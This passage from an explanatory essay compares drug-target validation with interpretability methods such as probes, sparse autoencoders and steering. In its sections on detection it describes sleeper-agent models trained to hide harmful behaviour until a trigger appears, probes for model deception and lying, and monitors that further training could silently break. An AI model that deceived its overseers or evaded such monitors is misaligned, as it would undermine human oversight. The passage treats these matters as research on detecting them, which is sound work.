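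MELK had looked like a well-supported target partly because RNA interference and drugs gave matching results. But many kinds of disturbance slow cell growth, so two imprecise methods can both slow it for unrelated reasons. Interpretability researchers can run the equivalent of Lin's test. Suppose someone changes a model's behaviour by steering (adding a multiple of a direction to the activations) and claims that this works through a particular component. If the claim is right, removing that component should stop the steering from working. If steering still changes the behaviour, the explanation is wrong even though the steering is effective.

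### Models that do not match patients

Mice and cell lines differ from patients in many ways, and it is hard to measure how much this matters. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues tried to measure this in their study of why trials stop early, which also looked at knockout mice, bred without a working copy of a particular gene. They counted a target as having mouse support if removing the matching gene gave mice signs that resembled the human disease.

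Mouse support, like human genetic support, was less common among trials that stopped because the drug did not seem to work. The odds ratios were 0.70 for mouse evidence and 0.61 for human evidence, so the mouse evidence was informative, though perhaps a little less so than the human evidence. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues do not test this difference. A rough calculation from their p-values, treating the two estimates as independent, suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

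These figures do not show how well mice predict a drug's effect. A knockout mouse shows whether a gene is involved in something like the disease. Before a trial, developers usually give the drug to an animal that already has an artificial version of the disease and see whether the animal improves. An animal model could be reliable for one of these purposes and unreliable for the other.

Some drug failures that people blame on differences between mice and humans may occur because the drug never worked in mice. Errington and colleagues report that the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. Earlier research had reported that these drugs slowed the disease in a mouse model. The institute found no benefit from any of them in the same model, which matched the results in patients for the eight drugs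 that had also failed in clinical trials with thousands of participants. Similarly, an interpretability finding from a small network that fails in a large one needs to be retested in the small network, because it may not hold there either.

### Measurements that improve while patients do not

Heart attacks are infrequent enough that a trial needs thousands of patients and several years to show that a drug prevents them. Developers therefore look first at a surrogate, a quicker measurement they expect to stand in for the outcome. HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, seemed a promising surrogate. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, as *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)* notes in its case for a large trial.

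The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to others, including LDL, the type that statins lower. Blocking CETP should therefore raise HDL cholesterol. Human genetic evidence also supported CETP as a drug target. *Unravelling HDL* describes several population studies in which people with less active CETP had more HDL cholesterol, less LDL cholesterol and less cardiovascular disease.

Torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial, with 15,067 patients. It raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol as intended, but the trial ended early because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports 49 cardiovascular deaths with torcetrapib against 35 without it, and 40 deaths from other causes against 20. Researchers later found that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure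 and the hormone aldosterone, effects that *Obicetrapib*, a review of these drugs, attributes to the molecule's structure, not to CETP inhibition. The trial was therefore a poor test of whether raising HDL cholesterol helps, because the harm could have masked any benefit.

Later CETP inhibitors did not have these side effects. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* gives the figures for dalcetrapib's and anacetrapib's effects on cholesterol, and *Familial Hypercholesterolemia* gives anacetrapib's outcome result.

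| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | up 72% | down 25% | more |
| Dalcetrapib | up 31–40% | no change | no benefit |
| Anacetrapib | up 138% | down 40% | fewer |

Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without changing LDL cholesterol, and patients did no better, which makes it the cleanest test. Niacin raises HDL cholesterol by a different mechanism, and it also had no effect on cardiovascular events when patients took it with a statin. The simplest explanation is that anacetrapib helped by lowering LDL cholesterol and that the rise in HDL cholesterol did little. The genetic studies could not have separated the effects of HDL and LDL cholesterol, because the same variants changed both. HDL cholesterol was much like unit h2 in the toy network, which correlated perfectly with the output but had no effect on it.

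Evacetrapib complicates this reading. It also lowers LDL cholesterol, but *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* lists it among the failures. A longer trial might have found a benefit, since the benefit of anacetrapib appeared mostly in later years of treatment, but this is a guess.

Regulators still approve drugs based on surrogates. In September 2026 the European Commission approved another CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, for high cholesterol, but required further evidence of efficacy, including the final results of an outcome trial (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026). LDL cholesterol has a much better record as a surrogate than HDL cholesterol. The cardiologist Kausik Ray says in an interview with Campbell (*Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026) that lowering LDL through five different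 pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease. When drugs with different side effects all change the same measurement and all help patients, the measurement is probably close to the cause of the disease.

The most recent disappointment involved the drug target lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a particle in the blood that carries cholesterol. Strong human genetic evidence had long supported it as a cause of cardiovascular disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 8,323 patients who already had such disease, the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% but did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent operations to restore blood flow to the heart.

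Ray still thinks that Lp(a) causes disease. He suggests that it may make the deposits in arteries less stable without adding to them, that treatment may need to start before a first heart attack or continue for longer, or that only patients with higher levels would benefit. Any of these could be right, but this trial doesn't distinguish between them. Genetic studies compare people with lifelong high or low Lp(a). A drug lowers it for a few years in people whose arteries have already changed, so a true cause of a disease can still be a poor drug target once the disease is established.

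### Checking the target and the mechanism

The pelacarsen trial was at least informative, because Lp(a) fell, which showed that the drug had done what its designers intended. Without that measurement, nobody could have known whether the drug was aimed at the wrong cause or had never reached its target. Developers use the term "target engagement" for proof that a drug binds its target in the right tissue and at the dose patients receive. They can measure it directly, for example by scanning for a radioactive tracer that competes with the drug for the same site, or indirectly, through a change that only the target should produce.

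Evidence of target engagement makes a negative result easier to interpret, but a positive result may still have another cause. OTS167, for example, inhibits MELK but stops cancer cells through another mechanism. Researchers can test whether an effect depends on the target by using a chemical probe, a molecule designed to act on one protein as selectively as possible. (These probes are unrelated to the classifiers that interpretability researchers call probes.) A good chemical probe comes with an inactive control, a molecule of nearly the same structure that does not bind the target. JQ1, for instance, blocks a family of proteins that help switch genes on, while its mirror image does not.

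Researchers treat one batch of cells with the probe and another with the same concentration of the twin, which serves as a matched control. If both have the same effect, the target cannot be responsible. If only the probe has the effect, the target is a much better candidate, though the small change that stops the twin from binding the target could also stop it from binding some other protein. Testing the probe in cells without the target, as Lin and colleagues did with OTS167, guards against that.

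AstraZeneca responded to its poor record by changing how it chose projects. Cook and colleagues (2014) reviewed the company's failures and set out the 5R framework for checking whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The tissue criterion includes target engagement. Morgan and colleagues (2018) then reported that the success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

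That is a large improvement, but we cannot tell from the comparison how much the framework contributed. AstraZeneca adopted the framework in 2011 after a period in which its results were below the industry average. If bad luck was part of the reason, the results would probably have improved anyway. The rest of the industry was also changing. Pfizer, which did not use the 5R framework, reported that its clinical success rate rose from 2% in 2010 to 21% in 2020. In addition, a drug usually takes longer than five years to get from target selection to the end of phase III, so most of the drugs that completed phase III in 2012–2016 must have had their targets chosen before the framework existed.

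A company can also raise its success rate without finding more drugs. Suppose that 4 of its 100 candidates would succeed. If the company learns to reject 79 of the 96 failures before they become candidates, 4 of the remaining 21 will succeed, which is 19%. This saves a great deal of money but yields the same 4 drugs. To isolate the framework's effect, a company would have to randomly assign similar projects to run with or without it, then wait a decade or more for the results. Researchers could test a checklist for interpretability claims in the same way much faster, because an experiment on a network can take days.

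## Correlational findings: probes and labelled features

Probes and sparse autoencoders are quick to run and can search a whole network without changing it. They often supply the candidates that researchers later test by intervention, just as genome-wide association studies supply candidate genes.

### How researchers make and score them

Researchers usually train a probe on the activations from a single layer, one of the network's successive stages of computation. Many studies record activations only at the last token (a word or part of a word). Researchers score the probe on texts it was not trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by chance.

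A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually write the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to score the labels. They gave the model each label and a set of passages with some tokens marked, and asked it in which passages the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. A label scored higher when the model answered more accurately.

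A feature can detect a concept well and still have the wrong label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Three explanations for a high score

A probe's high score on held-out texts shows that the activations predict the label on data like the training data. The network may or may not use this information to produce its output. The probe may instead have learned to detect something else that tends to accompany the property in the researcher's data.

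In the toy network, h2 is the unused copy. A correlate can mislead a researcher who is looking for politeness. Suppose every polite text in the dataset happens to have x = +1 and every rude one x = −1. A probe on h1 will then detect politeness perfectly, even on held-out texts, although the network receives no information about politeness.

Both errors occur in real models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, so a high score did not show that the model needed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a correlate of authorship when they tried to separate human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts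 more often ended in a space. Testing on held-out texts could not reveal the problem because those texts had the same difference in endings.

### Testing the probe on random labels

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for part of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech and used the same label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

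| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the largest can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to start with the simplest probe.

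Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A simple probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and the word alone often indicates its part of speech.

The score on random labels therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. One type of probe appeared to be the least selective on control tasks, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

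High selectivity is weaker evidence that activations encode a property than Barez and colleagues take it to be, because comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels does not rule out that the probe detects a correlate of the property. A probe that only detects whether a text ends with a full stop would do well at separating ChatGPT's texts from human ones and badly on random labels, so it would look highly selective.

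A better control preserves the correlation that might explain the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would still work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so a control probe could use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

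### Running the same analysis on an untrained network

If an analysis gives the same result on a network with random weights, the result is not evidence of anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

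The 2025 paper trained probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. It then calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of the 100 random networks matched the real one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

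On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the random networks at any layer. Probes for part of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

A sentiment probe can work on a random network because the network turns each word into a fixed but arbitrary list of numbers. Enough information about the words survives the random layers for a probe to learn which ones appear in positive reviews. The trained BERT may well use information about sentiment, but the probe's score gives little reason to think that training created that information. BERT compared more favourably with the random network in the later layers, and a larger sample might have shown a significant difference there.

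The paper also re-examined earlier evidence that language models contain a map of the world. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The model does seem to build up its representation of place, but with an ordinary probe, researchers would also have attributed to its layers the information already in the word vectors.

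Heap and colleagues ran the equivalent test for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions with re-randomised weights. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. They scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

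In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones. A researcher who saw only the high scores from the largest random network might have concluded that it had learned thousands of concepts.

Features from random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to label. In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of words, and one covered economic development and business. The result shows that a high average label score is poor evidence of learned concepts, and that researchers should at least check whether a feature responds to more than one word. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained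 models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training, and were nearly as good at predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72). However, one version let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

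The test on artificial data is more convincing because the true features were known. The activations were built from 3,200 features, and each of four types of autoencoder had the correct dictionary size. Three types reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67% of the variation, but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type found 99.9% of them. When the features varied in how often they occurred, as they probably do in language, even this type found only 43%, mainly the most common ones.

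### Comparing features with simpler methods

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the concepts a model uses, its features might also make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and detecting happiness in tweets. They compared probes built from up to 128 features with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this twice, once with the feature-based probes among the options and once without them.

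Including the feature-based probes slightly lowered the average score. They gave no overall benefit when there were few training examples or one class was much rarer than the other. They did worse than ordinary probes when some training labels were wrong.

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for feature-based probes, but on one dataset and with features from every token in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this whole-text approach on 60 datasets. The feature-based probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of the datasets when the ordinary probes used only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, so more than half of the wins had depended on a weak comparison.

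These results count against sparse autoencoders for building better probes, but they give little information about whether a particular feature is a cause. Predictive scores cannot distinguish h1 from h2, and even the true concepts might predict labels only slightly better than raw activations do.

### Testing on data where the correlate breaks down

The best way to expose a correlate is to find data where it no longer accompanies the property. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms", which detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC was 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A label that specified English would have been more accurate.

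Probes for lying have the same problem, with more serious consequences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind. But a probe trained on cases where the model was expected to lie scored about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each of them.

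*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies compliance as one likely correlate. If a model in the training data tells the truth when it is following instructions, a probe may learn to detect obedience. The paper describes a new probe trained on examples that included conflicting instructions, then tested where the instructions alone could not reveal whether an answer was honest. Breaking the correlation during training produced a much better detector, with an AUC of 0.976. It was the only probe that stayed above 0.9 in all three models tested.

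When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the right information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer was correct did well when trained separately on each task but transferred poorly between tasks, because the relationship between the activations and correctness changed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe trained on role-playing scenarios nearly matched a probe trained on the new scenarios once the researchers restricted it to 8 to 15 directions, which they chose using labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Somebody guarding against an unknown kind of deception would not have those examples.

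### Associations without a known gene

Shifted data help in much the same way as a second population helps a geneticist. Two neighbouring variants that people in one population nearly always inherit together may be inherited separately more often in another, and this can show which one is associated with the disease. This works for correlates such as punctuation or compliance, but not for h1 and h2, which are like two variants that nobody has ever inherited separately. Telling them apart takes an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction from the activations.

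Joshi and colleagues point out that confounding can also arise inside the network, when an earlier concept causes both the activations and the behaviour. For example, a model's representation of a request as dangerous might activate a feature for legal language and separately cause a refusal. The feature would then predict refusal on many kinds of data without contributing to it.

A genetic association is in one respect easier to interpret than a probe result, because a disease cannot change inherited variants, whereas a language model's output can change its later activations. The model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. A probe applied at the end of an answer may therefore detect only a refusal that the model has already written. Researchers can avoid this by recording the activations before the answer begins.

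### When detection is enough

A doctor can diagnose a disease from a protein whose level it raises, even if blocking the protein would not help the patient. Similarly, someone who wants to detect a model's misbehaviour may not need to know whether the signal they use causes it.

Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately train to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt indicating that the year is 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for them from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, once with "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" gave a direction that identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.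 The detector can be useful without a causal claim. However, detection may have been easy because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions could have detected it. Deception that researchers did not deliberately train into a model could be harder to detect.

Deception also takes different forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper bound because they chose the matches after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which types of deception matter to them and build probes for those.

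A monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable, because AUC does not depend on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it will catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. This may be acceptable if a second, more resource-intensive check follows, but not if each flag blocks a user.

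Causal evidence can still help predict how long a monitor will last. A monitor that reads h2 works perfectly as long as h2 remains a copy of x. Further training could change h2 and break the monitor without changing the model's output, so nobody watching the model's behaviour would notice. A monitor on h1 is safer, because a change to h1 would also change the output unless another part of the network compensated. Developers who rely on a purely correlational monitor should therefore retest it on fresh labelled examples whenever they update the model.

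## Steering: adding a direction and measuring the response

In the toy network, only h1 affects the output, so we can distinguish it from h2 by changing each unit's activation, but not with a probe. Steering makes the same kind of change in a real model by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations.

### Building a direction and adding it

The most common recipe starts with two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not, such as responses that refuse a request and responses that comply. The researcher records the activations for every text at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

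v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

This direction is called the difference of means. Researchers can also train a probe on the same activations and use its weights as v, or take v from a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, used to detect the feature in the activations, and a decoder direction, used to add it back when reconstructing them. Researchers usually steer with the decoder direction.

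The intervention itself is a single addition:

h → h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and α is the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activations. The researcher scores the target behaviour on prompts not used to build v, and some unrelated abilities to see what else changed.

The difference of means and the probe's weights can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same data. Suppose one unit carries a concept c, which is +1 or −1, plus some random noise n, and a second unit carries only the noise:

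u1 = c + n, u2 = n

The average of u1 differs by 2 between the two classes and the average of u2 is the same in both, so the difference of means points along u1 alone. The best probe computes u1 − u2, which cancels the noise and equals c exactly. It gives u2 as much weight as u1, although u2 on its own contains no information about c.

Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers compute. If they read only u1, the probe's direction wastes part of the push on u2, where it may disturb something else. If they compute u1 − u2, the probe's direction is better because a push of length 1 changes u1 − u2 by about 1.41 along that direction, compared with 1 along the difference of means. The recorded activations do not show which case holds, so finding out requires steering.

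### What a successful push shows

| Unit in the toy network | Can a probe read x from it? | Change in y after a push of 1 | Does it carry x to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| h2 | yes | 0 | no |
| h3 | no | 2 | no |

Steering correctly rules out h2, but it makes h3 look like the most important unit in the network, even though h3 is always 0 in normal use. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but not that the network normally uses that direction to produce it.

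A stricter test checks whether steering reproduces the effect of a real change in the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, measures steering this way and treats success as a sign that the model uses the signal for its decisions. But h3 would also pass this test. When x = −1, adding 1 to h3 changes y from −1 to +1, which is the network's output when x = +1.

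A probe would not find a direction made only of h3, so the risk is a direction that mixes h2 and h3. A probe could read x from the mixed direction because of h2, and adding that direction would steer the network because of h3, even though the network uses neither.

One partial safeguard is to compare the size of the push with how much the activations vary along that direction on ordinary text. For h3 the variation is zero, so any push produces activations that never occur on ordinary text. An effect from a push within the ordinary range is better evidence, though the push may still create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

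### The dose-response curve

A pharmacologist who tests a drug at one dose learns little about it. Too low a dose makes a good drug look useless, and too high a dose of almost anything will change how a cell behaves. Pharmacologists therefore test a range of doses and often fit the Hill equation to the results. With steering strength in place of dose, it is

E(α) = Emax · αⁿ / (αⁿ + α50ⁿ)

E(α) is the size of the effect at strength α, and Emax is the largest effect the intervention can produce. α50 is the strength that produces half of Emax, and n sets how steeply the curve rises.

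In an invented example, somebody steers a model towards refusing harmful requests. Without steering it refuses 20% of them, and steering can raise this to 80% at most, so Emax is 60 percentage points. The unwanted effect is lost accuracy on four-option multiple-choice maths questions. Accuracy starts at 75%, and guessing would give 25%, so the largest possible loss is 50 points.

| Strength α | Harmful requests refused | Share of maximum rise | Maths accuracy | Share of maximum loss |
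|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.20 | 74% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 72% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.80 | 65% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 76% | 0.94 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 79% | 0.98 | 35% | 0.80 |

Both effects follow the Hill equation with n = 2, but α50 is 2 for refusal and 8 for the loss of accuracy. The threshold is the lowest strength with an effect clearly larger than chance variation. For refusal it is 1 or a little less, and testing more prompts would lower it, because a larger test can detect a smaller effect. Refusal levels off at about 8, where doubling the strength adds only 3 points. Maths accuracy starts to fall noticeably between 2 and 4.

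Researchers who tested only α = 16 could report that refusals rose from 20% to 79%, and readers would not know that the model had lost most of its ability at maths. If they tested only α = 0.25, they would find a rise of less than one percentage point and might conclude that the direction is unrelated to refusal.

Selectivity can be calculated from the two values of α50:

selectivity = α50 for the unwanted effect / α50 for the wanted effect = 8 / 2 = 4

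The unwanted effect therefore reaches half its maximum only at four times the strength. A more cautious version divides the strength that causes 20% of the unwanted effect by the strength that achieves 80% of the wanted one. In the table this is 4/4, or 1, which leaves no safety margin.

Both versions divide one strength by another, so the units cancel. Dividing the effects themselves often makes no sense. If the unwanted effect is a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then accuracy points gained per point of perplexity has no natural scale, and using the logarithm of perplexity would change the result. Expressing each effect as a share of its own maximum avoids this problem but hides the effect's size. A direction that could raise refusals by only 2 points might produce the same column of shares as one with a much larger effect, so the report should also include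 the maximum effect, Emax.

The choice of which unwanted effect to measure matters just as much. A direction that makes the model refuse everything could leave its maths score unchanged if the test only compares the probabilities of the four answer options. Measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests would reveal the problem.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Many steering curves rise and then fall, unlike the Hill equation's curve, which levels off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on personas and other traits. Traits usually became more visible up to a low or moderate strength, then faded. As strength increased, the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

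The effect of increasing the steering strength also depends on the layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of controlling two of Google's Gemma models. At earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent up to a point and then less so, while at later layers its prominence mostly kept rising.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a model with a feature for hair while it continued a sentence that began "She saw". At a good strength, the model described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, past the peak, it wrote the word "hair" over and over. This output would score even higher on a count of hair-related words, but it would fail if judged on whether it was sensible text about hair. The same experiment can therefore give a curve that levels off or one that falls, depending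 on the measure.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why strong steering does this. Language models rescale their activations before using them. When αv is much larger than h, almost nothing of h remains after the rescaling, so the model's next-word predictions depend on the direction v alone, whatever the prompt was.

They also derived the shape of the curves for a simplified model and checked the result on eleven real models. The probability of most individual words related to the concept rises, then falls as a few words come to account for most of the probability. The probability that the concept appears at all mostly follows an S-shaped curve, like that of the Hill equation. It departs from that shape when punctuation becomes the most likely next token and the text breaks down.

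Their result for general performance is more useful for choosing a strength. Close to α = 0, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. The error has no linear term because training has already brought the model close to its best predictions, and a small push in either direction makes them slightly worse. If the wanted effect grows roughly in proportion to α at first, weak steering produces the most effect relative to the damage.

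When a curve rises and then falls, fitting the Hill equation to all of it will underestimate the peak and misplace α50. It is better to fit only the rising part, or to skip the equation and plot the measurements, marking the strength at which the effect peaks.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A smooth average curve can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. If steering raises a score by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average rises by 0.8 and the method appears to work.

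In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that this was common in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as a wish for power. For each question, they measured the model's preference for that answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means steering worked as intended, but in several datasets the slope was negative for almost half the questions.

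The position of the answer explained part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the trait was option A or option B in the data used to build the direction, so the direction should not have favoured either letter. But steering still worked better in some datasets when the trait was option A, and in others when it was option B. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

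When Tan and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the directions usually still worked, but less well on average. Whether a trait could be steered depended more on the dataset than on which of the two models they used.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a researcher can check for before steering. The vector v is the average difference in activations across pairs of training examples. Steering was less reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in dissimilar directions, and when the activations for the two behaviours did not form clearly separate groups. In the first case, v may be an average of several unrelated differences.

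These results are a strong reason to report the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect, alongside the average effect. Tan and colleagues tested old models, so their figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in current ones.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

AxBench shows that detection and steering performance can differ widely. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each Gemma model. They scored detection by AUC on labelled passages. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, they chose the steering strength that scored best on half the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

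| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high at steering. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked better than every form of steering, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions.

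Arad and colleagues suggest that many features are good at either detecting patterns in the input or steering the output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most are on this list. It has a high output score if boosting it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," makes a token on the list much more likely to come next. In the two Gemma models, high input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third, and few features scored high on both.

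Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The scores at the two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but they scored 0.293 and 0.387 in their own run without the filter. Filtering therefore improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail, so the remaining ones may simply be easier to steer.

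Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that correlation can identify good steering features. They matched autoencoder features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. They also filtered features by output score, but omitting this step made only a modest difference.

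This seems to contradict AxBench, where better detection did not help. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and had to find a feature for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever concepts had a close match. A match may be a good sign for steering only when it is almost perfect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that, across several tasks and steering methods, the most highly correlated features were not the best set to steer with.

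The fairest comparison of detecting and steering comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A direction can appear to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. They therefore adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole series of directions between a probe and the difference of means:

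w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (difference of means)

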